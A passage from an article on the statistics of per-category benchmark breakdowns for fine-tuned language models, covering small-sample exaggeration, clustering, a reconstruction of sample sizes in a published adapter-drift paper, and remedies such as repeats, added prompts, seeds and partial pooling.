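A developer who mainly wants to know about one type can avoid most of this drawback by naming that type in advance. A company that depends on JSON could declare before the run that it will test JSON output separately at the ordinary threshold. The nine losses and one gain would then count as significant, but not if the company chose JSON after looking at the table.

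### Why small types top the list of largest shifts

A summary that lists the five largest gains and losses tends to fill up with rare types, even if fine-tuning had no effect. If both models have a true rate of 80% on a type, and their results on each prompt are independent, the standard deviation of the shift is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is about 18 points for 10 examples and 7 points for 66. A shift of 20 points or more in either direction would occur by chance 39% of the time with 10 examples, but about 0.3% with 66.

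By the same calculation, if all 25 IFEval types had a true rate of 80% before and after fine-tuning, the largest shift by chance would typically be about 25 points. About half the time, that shift would be in one of the four rarest types, which together contain only 6% of the constraints. In practice, the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes all the shifts smaller, but rare types still vary the most.

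A developer can compare two sets of responses from the base model, and the largest shifts in the resulting table give a sense of what sampling alone can produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind. The test works only if the model samples its responses, because greedy decoding makes the two runs nearly identical.

#### Errors of size and sign

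Choosing rows because they are extreme or significant also makes their shifts look larger than they are. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe two errors that a significant result can contain: a Type M (magnitude) error, where the estimate exaggerates the real effect, and a Type S (sign) error, where the estimate has the wrong sign. By their calculations, exaggeration becomes a problem when a test's power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%.

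In their main example, a study of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but known influences seldom change the sex ratio at birth by more than one or two percentage points. In a study of this size, only an observed difference of about 6.5 points or more could reach significance. If the true difference were one point, a significant result would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

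The same reasoning applies to rare constraint types. With ten examples, a shift must be at least 60 points to pass the exact test, so if the real fall is 30 points, any significant estimate will be at least twice too large. Readers who skip the test and look only at the direction of each shift are more likely to get the sign wrong. If a model's true rate on a type falls from 85% to 75% and its results are again independent, ten examples will show a gain about one time in five. With 66 examples, that happens about 6% of the time.

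Attia and colleagues' results contain a likely case of exaggeration. They report that Llama 3.1, after fine-tuning on poetry, gained 10.0, 8.0 and 2.7 points on idioms in its three runs, an average of 6.9. Only the first gain was significant, and reporting that run alone would have put the gain at 10 points.

Lakens, Mesquida and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these two measures don't help researchers design studies or interpret results. They prefer to test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size that matters, and to report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. The critical effect size is easy to report in a breakdown because it depends mostly on a type's support. Reporting it also avoids the hardest part of Gelman and Carlin's method, which requires a realistic guess at the true effect from outside evidence.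 Developers who fine-tune a model on their own data rarely have such evidence for each constraint type. Still, both sides agree that significant results from small samples tend to overstate effects.

### Several constraints in one response

The formulas so far assume that examples are independent, but constraints in the same response are not; they form what statisticians call a cluster. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for correlation within each cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was almost twice as large.

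IFEval's clusters are much smaller, with at most three constraints each. In the worst case, all the constraints in a prompt would pass or fail together. The variance of the constraint-level score would then rise by a factor of (305 × 1 + 179 × 4 + 57 × 9) / 834, or 1.84, and the standard error and the width of the aggregate's interval would rise by a factor of 1.36. Clustering has almost no effect on the interval for a single constraint type, because a prompt rarely contains the same type twice.

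Clustering links the scores in different rows, since a few responses in the wrong language can lower several of them at once. The prompt keys in the saved records show whether the failures in different rows come from the same responses.

Repeated sampling produces larger clusters. If a model answers each of ten prompts five times, there are 50 verdicts but only ten prompts, so a formula that uses n = 50 gives an interval much too narrow. It is better to average the five verdicts for each prompt first, or to resample whole prompts in a bootstrap. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, provides paired tests, clustered errors and corrections for multiple comparisons. None of its methods is new, and most have been standard in other sciences for decades.

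In the coding benchmark of Huang and colleagues, 12 models produced 37,616 usable verdicts, more than 3,000 per model, but all of them came from 60 coding items. If the verdicts were independent, the 2.8-point lead of the top model, Claude Opus 4.7, over the next, GPT-5.5, would be about three standard errors, which is normally strong evidence. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the intervals with the item as the unit, using the results that all 12 models shared, they could no longer separate any model from its neighbour in the ranking.

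### Whether to leave small types out

Publishing only the total score, or hiding every type with fewer than 30 examples, would prevent false alarms, but readers tend to assume that if no problem is reported, there is none. In IFEval, the 30-example cutoff would hide 11 of the 25 types, including JSON output.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in medicine. A trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although its planners had calculated that they needed 1,800. It had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Similarly, only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks were significant, but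 all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Because most of the individual trials were not significant, doctors took a long time to recognize the treatment's value.

An unchanged score in a category with few examples is weak evidence that fine-tuning did no harm there. If the base model and the fine-tuned model get identical verdicts on all ten "choose from these options" prompts, the model could still have lost up to 26% of such prompts in general, because a loss rate of 26% would leave ten random prompts untouched about 5% of the time. With 66 unchanged prompts, the corresponding limit is 4.4%. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes better ways to support a claim that nothing important changed. One is the equivalence test, in which the analyst decides what size of change would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Ten examples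 can never rule out a change of more than 10 percentage points.

A change in a small category can be informative without being statistically significant. If a category had 9 passes before fine-tuning and 6 after, Bowyer and colleagues' simpler Bayesian method, which ignores the pairing and starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, gives a 93% probability that performance in that category has truly become worse. That probability is too high if the analyst picked the category because it had changed the most, or has reason to think fine-tuning seldom affects it. But it would be odd to treat such a category like one whose results didn't change.

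How much evidence a row needs depends on what the developer will do with the result. Checking a false alarm on "choose from these options" means spending perhaps ten minutes reading a few pairs of responses, while ignoring a real loss could break a customer's software, so an uncorrected p-value of 0.2 may be reason enough to look. Telling customers that the new model is worse at multiple-choice replies requires much stronger evidence, usually from pooling related instruction types or writing more prompts.

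Categories with few examples can stay in the table if readers can see how few there are. Radau's tables give the number of questions at each level of difficulty and mark the hardest level, which has only 18, with a warning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100.0% there and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%, a gap of two questions. A breakdown of a fine-tuned model's results can do the same by printing the counts beside the rates. Readers are much less likely to misread "9 of 10 before, 6 of 10 after, three lost, none gained" than "−30 points".

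## A published breakdown examined: the adapter labelled "instruction-tuned"

*Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, which Junyi Zou released in March 2026, contains a real breakdown much like the invented one in the earlier sections. The model scored lower on IFEval with a LoRA adapter trained to follow instructions than without it, and the losses varied greatly across constraint types. The paper's text and tables don't list the supports, but a reader can work out the likely ones from the printed rates.

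### The adapters and the drift score

Developers often choose an adapter by its label and assume that "instruction-tuned" means better at following instructions. Zou tested this assumption by running a base model and two adapters on IFEval and a set of numeric problems. One adapter was trained on numeric reasoning and the other on instructions, though the paper doesn't describe the training data. The score for the numeric problems, called numeric match, is based on whether the final number in a response is correct.

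| | Numeric match | IFEval, constraint level | IFEval, prompt level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.133 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| Numeric adapter | 0.309 | 0.271 | 0.179 |
| Instruction adapter | 0.632 | 0.271 | 0.143 |

The instruction adapter improved numeric match by 50 points, nearly three times as much as the adapter trained for it, while prompt-level accuracy on IFEval fell by 10.7 points. Zou calls this mismatch capability drift and measures it with a drift score:

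drift score = gain on the other task − gain on the task in the label.

For the instruction adapter, the other task is the numeric one, and the labelled task is IFEval, measured at prompt level. The score is therefore (0.632 − 0.133) − (0.143 − 0.250) = 0.499 + 0.107 = 0.606. With constraint-level accuracy instead, it is 0.541.

About four fifths of the 0.606 comes from the numeric gain, which depends on how the numeric answers are scored. Under exact match, a stricter measure that Zou also reports, the base model and the instruction adapter both score zero, and the drift score would fall to 0.107. The adapter may have learned to solve more problems, or to finish with a number that the scorer can find. Zou avoids calling the gain better reasoning.

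### More seeds, models and benchmarks

Zou repeated the comparison with different random seeds, base models and adapter settings. These are some of the drift scores, with the standard deviation where there was more than one run. The rank is the number of columns in LoRA's thin matrix B.

| Base model | Adapter setting | Runs | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | rank 16 | 5 | 0.511 ± 0.178 |
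| Qwen3-8B | rank 8 | 5 | 0.495 ± 0.150 |
| Qwen3-14B | rank 16 | 2 | 0.667 ± 0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | rank 16 | 2 | 0.394 ± 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | rank 32 | 1 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | rank 16, attention layers only, low learning rate | 1 | −0.040 |

The drift score is positive in 20 of the full table's 21 rows, which cover five base models. The exception is the last row above. The same setting gave scores between 0.284 and 0.617 on the other four models, so the setting alone doesn't explain the negative result. Zou therefore describes the mismatch as recurrent but not universal.

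The numeric gain recurs. If Qwen3-8B starts at 0.25 on IFEval, it can lose at most 0.25, so an average drift score of 0.511 requires an average numeric gain of at least 0.26. But we can't tell from the drift scores whether the IFEval loss recurs. A score of 0.5 could mean that numeric match rose by 0.4 and IFEval fell by 0.1, or that numeric match rose by 0.6 and IFEval also rose by 0.1. Zou plots the two gains for each run, but the plot's dividing line marks where they are equal, so a run in which IFEval improved still falls on the "drift" side if numeric match improved more. The paper's text and tables give the separate IFEval change only for the main example.

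Zou also ran two other instruction-following benchmarks on three base models, with and without an instruction adapter:

| Base model | IFBench, base | IFBench, adapter | FollowBench, base | FollowBench, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.143 | 0.116 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.139 | 0.119 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The IFBench scores all fell slightly, while the FollowBench scores rose. Zou plausibly attributes the disagreement to the benchmarks defining instruction following differently. The opposite pattern also occurs. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a Tülu model for meeting checkable constraints, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The FollowBench result is still hard to interpret, because Zou used a rule-based score without explaining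 its scale. Two capable chat models also scored exactly zero before fine-tuning, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

### The breakdown

To find out where the IFEval loss came from, Zou compared the instruction adapter with the base model by category and by constraint type:

| Row | Level | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | category | 0.5 to 0.0 |
| Detectable format | category | −0.2 |
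| Include keywords | type | −1.0 |
| Letter a set number of times | type | up |
| No commas | type | up |

The paper calls the breakdown descriptive and advises that "low-support types should be interpreted cautiously", but it doesn't say which types have low support, so readers can't tell how cautious to be about any particular row. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that the adapter destroyed the model's ability to answer in a given language or include a given word, and improved its control of letters and punctuation. Zou doesn't claim this, but the paper does describe the language score as dropping "sharply", which is easier to remember than the warning.

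### Working out the support from the rates

A pass rate is a whole number of passes divided by the support, so each printed rate rules out many possible supports. In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) used this kind of arithmetic to check psychology papers. If 52 people each give a whole-number rating, the average can round to 6.27 or 6.29 but not 6.28. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average. For rates printed to three decimal places, the method works for supports of up to about 1,000 examples.

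The instruction adapter's prompt-level accuracy of 0.143 is impossible on IFEval's full set of 541 prompts, where 77 passes give 0.142 and 78 give 0.144. So the adapter was probably tested on a smaller set. The base model's 0.250 is possible with a set of up to 500 prompts only if the number of prompts is a multiple of four. The smallest multiple of four that also allows 0.143 is 28, with four passes. A set of 28 also fits the numeric adapter's 0.179, which is 5/28 rounded. If the three rates were arbitrary three-decimal numbers, there would be only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that any set size up to 28 would fit them all.

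The same method gives 48 constraints. A set of 28 IFEval prompts contains between 28 and 84, and 48 is the only number in that range that fits the printed rates.

| | Prompts passed, of 28 | Constraints met, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7 | 15 |
| Numeric adapter | 5 | 13 |
| Instruction adapter | 4 | 13 |

A small inconsistency in the paper supports the figure of 48. The base model's constraint-level accuracy is 0.313 in one table and 0.312 in another. Both could be 15/48, which is exactly 0.3125, because software differs in how it rounds an exact half. However, numeric match for the instruction adapter also differs between these tables (0.632 and 0.640), by more than rounding can explain, so the tables may come from separate runs.

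On these counts, the instruction adapter has a net loss of three prompts. Even if it lost three and gained none, the exact paired test gives p = 0.25. The net loss in constraints is two, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

#### How far to trust these counts

The counts are inferred, and larger sets also fit. With 56 prompts and 96 constraints, the base model would have passed 14 prompts and the instruction adapter eight. If six prompts flipped from pass to fail and none flipped back, p would be 0.031, so the conclusion about significance depends on the smaller set of 28 prompts and 48 constraints being correct. The smaller set is more likely, because with 56 prompts the three pass counts would all have to be even, which happens by chance one time in eight. IFEval prompts also average 1.54 constraints, so 28 prompts would typically contain 43 and 56 would typically contain 86.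 Both 48 and 96 are above these typical counts, but 48 is less unusual for its number of prompts.

The argument also assumes that each rate comes from a single run. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a critic who judged some averages in a study of smell impossible. The researchers replied that each person's score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible. Similarly, two runs on all 541 prompts could average 0.143, with 155 passes out of 1,082. But Zou's appendix lists a drift score of 0.606 for one run of Qwen3-8B. That run is almost certainly the main example, so averaging is unlikely.

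The breakdown gives a separate reason to doubt that the full benchmark was used. The full benchmark has 39 "include keywords" examples, so a change of −1.0, even after rounding to one decimal place, would mean a net loss of at least 38 passes on this type alone. The printed constraint-level rates would correspond to a net loss of only 35 passes across all 834 constraints. Both losses are possible if other types gained enough passes, but a model would rarely lose such a simple skill so completely.

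Zou also tested a third adapter, trained for a specialist domain, which scored 0.345 at constraint level and 0.148 at prompt level. Neither rate is possible with 48 constraints or 28 prompts. Both are possible with the full benchmark (288 of 834 constraints and 80 of 541 prompts), but so are many other pairs of three-decimal rates. The third adapter may have answered a different set of prompts, or some of its responses may be missing. In either case, its scores can't safely be compared with the others in the table.

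The IFBench results look more complete. All six pass rates correspond to whole numbers of passes out of 294, the number of prompts in Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of the benchmark, but several don't for the 300 prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues describe. Assuming 294 prompts, the adapters reduced the number of passes from 36 to 33 for Qwen3-8B, from 42 to 34 for Qwen3-14B and from 41 to 35 for Llama.

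### What the rows probably contain

Dividing 48 constraints among 25 types leaves fewer than two per type. If the sample has roughly the same mixture as IFEval, the rows in Zou's breakdown have about this much support:

| Row | Support in full IFEval | Expected among 48 constraints | Among the first 48 in IFEval's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 31 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Detectable format | 157 | 9.0 | 10 |
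| Include keywords | 39 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Letter a set number of times | 33 | 1.9 | 3 |
| No commas | 66 | 3.8 | 4 |

With so few examples in the row, a language rate of exactly 0.5 requires an even number of them. In a random sample of 48 constraints, two language examples are about four times as likely as four. The drop from 0.5 to 0.0 is therefore probably due to one response, with the base model meeting one of two constraints and the adapter meeting neither. The fall of 0.2 in detectable format is consistent with two fewer passes out of ten, and the fall of 1.0 for "include keywords" could come from two examples, or even one, changing from pass to fail.

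The last column of the table tests the guess that the sample came from the start of the benchmark's file, since developers often save time by running only the first few prompts. IFEval's first 32 prompts, ending with key 1154, contain exactly 48 constraints, and their counts of language and format constraints match the printed changes. Of the 21 constraint types in that slice, 13 have only one or two examples. One of its two language prompts asks whether hamburgers are sandwiches and requires an answer in Kannada, and the other asks for a way to grade software engineers, written in Punjabi. A small model could easily manage one of these and not the other.

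However, the prompt-level rates of 0.143 and 0.179 are impossible with 32 prompts. For the guess to hold, four prompts would have to be missing from the prompt-level score but not from the constraint-level score, and there is no obvious reason for that. Whichever prompts Zou used, the slice is still a useful example of how little data the rows contain in a sample of this size.

With so few examples in each row, the list of largest changes could look much the same even if the adapter had not affected the model's ability to follow instructions. Each row is a hypothesis to test on more prompts. The row for answering in a requested language is among those more worth testing, because losing that ability would matter to many users and the full benchmark already has 31 examples.

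### A base score that is too low

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a prompt-level strict accuracy of 75.1% for Qwen3-8B on all 541 IFEval prompts, or 73.8% if the model reasons before it answers. Scoring covered only the final answers. Zou's base model, apparently also Qwen3-8B, scored 25.0%.

The small sample can't explain this. A model that passes 75% of prompts would pass seven or fewer out of 28 less than once in ten million samples. Something in the set-up must have lowered the score, such as a missing chat template, a tight length limit or reasoning text left in the responses. Such a fault may affect the base model and the adapter differently, so it could distort the shifts as well.

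Zou had encountered a similar problem in earlier work, *When Domain Pretraining Interferes with Instruction Alignment* (2026). Combining two medical adapters for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model made it write out its reasoning again, even with a template meant to prevent this. A score for word overlap with the reference answers fell from 17.84 to 6.50, while average accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed (0.777 and 0.778). Zou also warns that loading the wrong adapter or using a mismatched template can produce misleading comparisons. There is no direct evidence that any of this happened in the IFEval runs, but a base score 50 points below the expected one is reason enough to read the responses before interpreting the shifts.

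### Whether the title's claim holds

The title claims only that the adapter did not make the model better at following verifiable instructions, which is weaker than claiming it made the model worse. The evidence for this weaker claim is reasonable. If the adapter lost five prompts and gained two, the 95% interval for the prompt-level shift on 28 prompts would run from about −29 to +7 points. A large improvement is unlikely under that set-up, though a gain of a few points is possible.

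The IFBench results, which Zou presents as supplementary, are probably better evidence. They cover about ten times as many prompts, and the score fell for all three models, but they don't establish a decline either. Qwen3-14B's net loss of eight prompts would be significant if at most two prompts had changed from fail to pass, but the paper doesn't report how many did. At the least, the adapters didn't help much, even though the benchmark left plenty of room for improvement.

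Zou's practical advice to test an adapter on several tasks before using it still holds. This adapter was labelled "instruction-tuned" but raised numeric match by 50 points, which is a good reason to test, whatever happened to the Kannada prompt.

### What would have settled the matter

Printing the counts would have taken no extra experiments. If the inference is right, the language row would read "1 of 2 before, 0 of 2 after", and few readers would take it for a collapse. Readers could also have run the paired test themselves if the breakdown had included the number of gains and losses in each row and for the whole benchmark. Publishing the saved responses would have let them find out why the base score was so low.

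Reporting the IFEval shift for every run, next to the drift score, would help support the claim that the mismatch recurs. If ten runs of Qwen3-8B all passed fewer IFEval prompts after training, that would be good evidence that this kind of training does some harm on those prompts. It would be weaker evidence about other prompts, because retraining the adapter with a new seed doesn't add new prompts to the test.

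Running all 541 prompts would have done the most to show whether the drop was real. A fall of 10.7 points would then be a net loss of about 58 prompts. A base model at 25% passes only 135 prompts, so at the extreme the adapter could lose all 135 and gain 77 others, and even that result would be highly significant. There would also be enough keyword and language examples to show whether either score had really collapsed.

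## Getting more evidence on a small category

A developer who sees a large fall in a row with ten or 17 examples doesn't have to accept the uncertainty. Several methods can reduce it, but each deals with a different source of error:

| Method | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same prompts again | Luck in which response a model happened to give | More responses |
| Adding prompts of the same type | Luck in which prompts the benchmark contains | Writing and checking the prompts |
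| Training with several seeds | Luck in a single training run | More training runs |
| Partial pooling | Exaggerated shifts in small rows | A real collapse may look minor |

### Running the same prompts again

When a model samples its responses, each prompt has its own probability of a pass, perhaps 90% for one and 40% for another. Miller therefore splits the chance error of a pass rate into two parts. With n prompts and K responses to each,

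variance of the pass rate = (B + W/K) / n.

B, the between-prompt variance, is the variance of the pass probability p across prompts. W, the within-prompt variance, is the average of p(1 − p) across prompts. Repeating each prompt more times shrinks only the W/K term, while adding prompts shrinks the whole expression.

In Miller's worked example, the pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. For a constraint type with ten prompts, the standard error of the pass rate is then:

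| Responses per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| Unlimited | 9.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. Even unlimited repeats reduce the variance by only two thirds, the same reduction as using 30 prompts with one response each.

The same formula works for a shift, but B then measures how much the true change varies from prompt to prompt. If fine-tuning lowers every prompt's pass probability by about the same amount, B is close to zero and repeats are very effective. If it sharply lowers the pass probability of a few prompts and leaves the rest unchanged, repeats can show which prompts were affected, but not how common such prompts are elsewhere.

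Greedy decoding makes W zero, but Miller warns that it can increase B. In a true/false version of the example, greedy decoding turns every prompt into a certain pass or a certain fail, and B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error with ten prompts is then 15.8 points again, and repeats cannot reduce it. Greedy decoding is still the right choice for testing a model that will run that way.

#### Four questions, 200 answers

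The GPT study by Xu and Wu includes some very small categories with a great many repeats. They sorted the 500 knowledge questions by discipline, with 50 answers to each question from every model. These are some of the average scores:

| Discipline | Questions | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military science | 4 | 54.5% | 27.0% | 43.0% |
| Law | 6 | 37.3% | 61.3% | 55.3% |
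| Education | 10 | 50.6% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
| Medicine | 57 | 71.3% | 68.1% | 74.4% |
| Engineering | 135 | 66.5% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Science | 180 | 62.8% | 63.4% | 62.9% |

Each military science score comes from 200 answers, so the difference between two models has a sampling standard error of at most five points. GPT-5.5 is therefore almost certainly worse than GPT-5.4 on these four questions. But a single question that went from always right to always wrong would lower the average by 25 points, which is nearly all of the 27.5-point fall. Even if all four questions got worse, an exact test that treats each question as one observation would give p = 0.125, so the table is weak evidence about military science in general.

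The small disciplines also changed the most, despite all the repeats. Law rose by 24 points and then fell by six, while none of the three disciplines with more than 50 questions moved by more than about six points between any two models.

#### What single runs miss

Repeats are most useful for finding which prompts changed. Cacioli had Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 answer 2,000 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. A question counted as reliably changed if its two pass rates differed by more than typical sampling error could explain. Cacioli compared this with one greedy run per model. Of the 425 reliably changed questions, 179 (42%) didn't flip in the greedy runs. Of the 329 questions that did flip, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed.

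Cacioli's summary describes the second figure as 25% of unchanged questions, but by these counts only about 5% of unchanged questions flipped. Some of the disagreement may also come from the decoding method, because a greedy response is not typical of responses sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Still, Xu and Wu found a similar result with single sampled responses, which missed about half of the reliable changes.

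Many of the repeats added nothing, because Llama 3 got 1,430 of the 2,000 questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Strong models also tend to pass a given IFEval prompt either almost always or almost never, so a developer can start with three or four runs and add more only if the results vary.

Repeating only the category in question takes relatively few responses. Ten responses from both models to each of IFEval's 17 JSON prompts make 340, fewer than one model needs for a single pass through the full benchmark. The developer should calculate the error from the observed spread, though, because repeated evaluations often vary more than independent coin tosses would, especially for AI agents, according to Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables*.

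### Adding prompts of the same type

Dong and colleagues found a cheap way to produce more prompts when they built IFEval++, an extension of IFEval. A language model wrote nine variants of each of the 541 prompts, three by each of these methods:

- **Rewording.** The variant makes the same request in different words, so the checker's parameters stay the same.
- **Adding a distractor.** The variant has an extra constraint that doesn't conflict with the original ones, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The checkers ignore the extra constraint.
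- **Changing the parameters or the task.** "At least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". A constraint without parameters, such as JSON output, stays the same but applies to a different task.

Such variants can contain the same kinds of flaws as the original prompts, so Dong and colleagues screened them with GPT-5-mini and replaced those that failed until every prompt had nine that passed. The check missed three of 3,000 planted errors, which were separate from the 900 used to refine it.

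#### Varying only the word count

Before building IFEval++, Dong and colleagues tested how much a single number in a prompt can matter. They took 48 IFEval prompts with a word-count constraint and turned each into a template with a blank for the number. They filled in every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, pairing each number with "at least", "at most" and "around", which made 10,944 prompts.

Qwen3-8B's results were highly sensitive to the number. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made the model fail many of the prompts, although the second limit is easier to meet. "Around" was the hardest of the three. Since any change to a prompt can change a model's response, some of these failures may be largely due to chance. Either way, IFEval's result for "number of words" depends partly on which 52 numbers its prompts contain. A developer who varies them gets a steadier rate and can see whether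 a loss is limited to, for example, long responses.

#### Why ten variants are not ten prompts

If a model can't write valid JSON for a product description, it will probably also fail when the request is reworded. Variants of one prompt therefore provide less evidence than separate prompts.

In the IFEval++ results, passes and failures clearly cluster by prompt. Dong and colleagues report how often a model passes all ten versions of a prompt. GPT-5 passes 95.9% of the original prompts, so if the ten results were independent, it would pass all ten versions about 66% of the time. It actually does so 78.4% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B passes 58.0% of the originals, so independence would give 0.4%, but the actual figure is 22.2%.

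Miller's clustered standard error for MGSM gives a rough idea of how much evidence variants add. It is 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the test's 2,500 questions (250 problems in ten languages) provide only as much evidence as about 700 independent questions. If variants of IFEval prompts are as closely related as those translations, ten prompts in ten versions each provide as much evidence as about 28 separate prompts, and adding more versions would never raise that above about 35.

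Variants also require generating more responses. A full run of IFEval++ takes ten times as many as IFEval, though a developer can again restrict the run to the category in question.

#### Writing new prompts

New prompts about different tasks are better evidence than variants. Dussolle and colleagues had a language model draft prompts for French, Spanish and Japanese. A native speaker of each language then selected and edited the drafts and set the checkers' parameters by hand. This produced 522 prompts, but they cover so many constraint types that some types have only four.

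A developer who doubts the result for only one instruction type can write new prompts for that type alone. The existing checker can score them, so the developer only has to find varied tasks and check that each prompt matches its parameters. For JSON output, the tasks might be invoices, recipes, timetables and bug reports, preferably in the proportions that users send them.

The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the loss. Suppose 15% of all prompts of this kind go from pass to fail and 5% go from fail to pass, so the pass rate falls by ten points. A paired test needs roughly 160 prompts to detect that drop 80% of the time.

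The new prompts should also have their own row. The developer wrote them because the old ones produced an unusually large shift, and part of that shift is probably luck. Combining the old and new prompts would leave some of that luck in the new estimate. If scores fall 30 points on the original ten prompts and five points on 160 new ones, it is better to report both results than one average.

### Training with several seeds

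More prompts and more responses measure one fine-tuned model more precisely. That is enough for a developer deciding whether to release that model. But a claim that a dataset or training method damages JSON output applies to every model that could be trained that way, and one training run can't show whether the damage came from the dataset or method or from chance.

The luck comes from the random seed, a number that determines the order of the training data and the adapter's starting weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight Qwen model to reason in Greek. They ran the same LoRA training three times and changed only the seed:

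| Seed | Average score | Logic questions | Answers without the required final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The original model scored 77.2 on average. Someone who trained only with seed 43 would have concluded that the recipe did serious harm, while someone who trained only with seed 44 would have concluded that it did almost none. Category scores varied more between seeds than the average did, with logic scores up to 20.6 points apart. The last column matters most for instruction following, because every prompt told the model to end with an answer in a set form. Depending on the seed, a single run could have shown the model nearly always following this instruction or breaking it in two answers out of five.

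Part of the difference in logic came from a change in the model's default guess. With one change of seed, the share of "true" statements that the model correctly labelled fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results for "false" and "unknown" stayed the same.

The logic score was unsteady, but other behaviour was stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. A developer therefore can't assume that one row is as stable as another.

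#### How many seeds

To compare two recipes, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs each recipe needs:

runs per recipe = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 4.4 points, the formula gives about 11 runs per recipe for a 6.3-point difference and about 40 for a 3.2-point one, and neither was feasible. Three runs are also too few to estimate σ precisely, since its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

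The standard deviation of the three logic scores is about 11 points, so detecting a ten-point change in that category would take about 27 runs per recipe. A before-and-after comparison needs about half as many, or 14 training runs for a single row, because only the fine-tuned model varies.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, used three seeds and notes that comparisons across several are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Three seeds won't settle whether a ten-point change is real, but they can show that a result is unstable, and they may be enough to confirm a large, consistent effect. For example, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, yet fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case.

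Models fine-tuned with different seeds can get similar scores and still answer some questions differently. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two models with different seeds disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. A few changed answers in a category can therefore come from the seed, even when the total score is very stable.

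### Partial pooling

Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, needs no new responses. It treats the constraint types as related and pulls each row's shift towards the common mean, moving the noisiest rows most.

Suppose that the average shift over all types is zero and that the true shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight points. Most types then truly change by less than eight points, and very few by more than 20. If a row has an observed shift with standard error s, the best estimate of its true shift is

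pooled shift = observed shift × 8² / (8² + s²).

The standard errors below are typical for types with ten and 66 examples:

| Examples | Observed shift | Standard error | Share kept | Pooled shift | Probability of a real fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 | 18 | 16% | −5 | 75% |
| 66 | −15 | 7 | 57% | −8.5 | 95% |

The 30-point drop shrinks to about five points and the 15-point drop to about 8.5, so their order reverses. A developer with time to investigate only one should probably choose the larger type. Sorting a breakdown by pooled shift keeps rare types from dominating the list of "largest changes".

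The developer has to estimate the common mean and the true spread from the breakdown itself. A simple way to estimate the spread is to subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed shifts, then take the square root. This estimate is imprecise with 25 noisy rows. If the subtraction gives zero or less, the method shrinks every row all the way to the mean.

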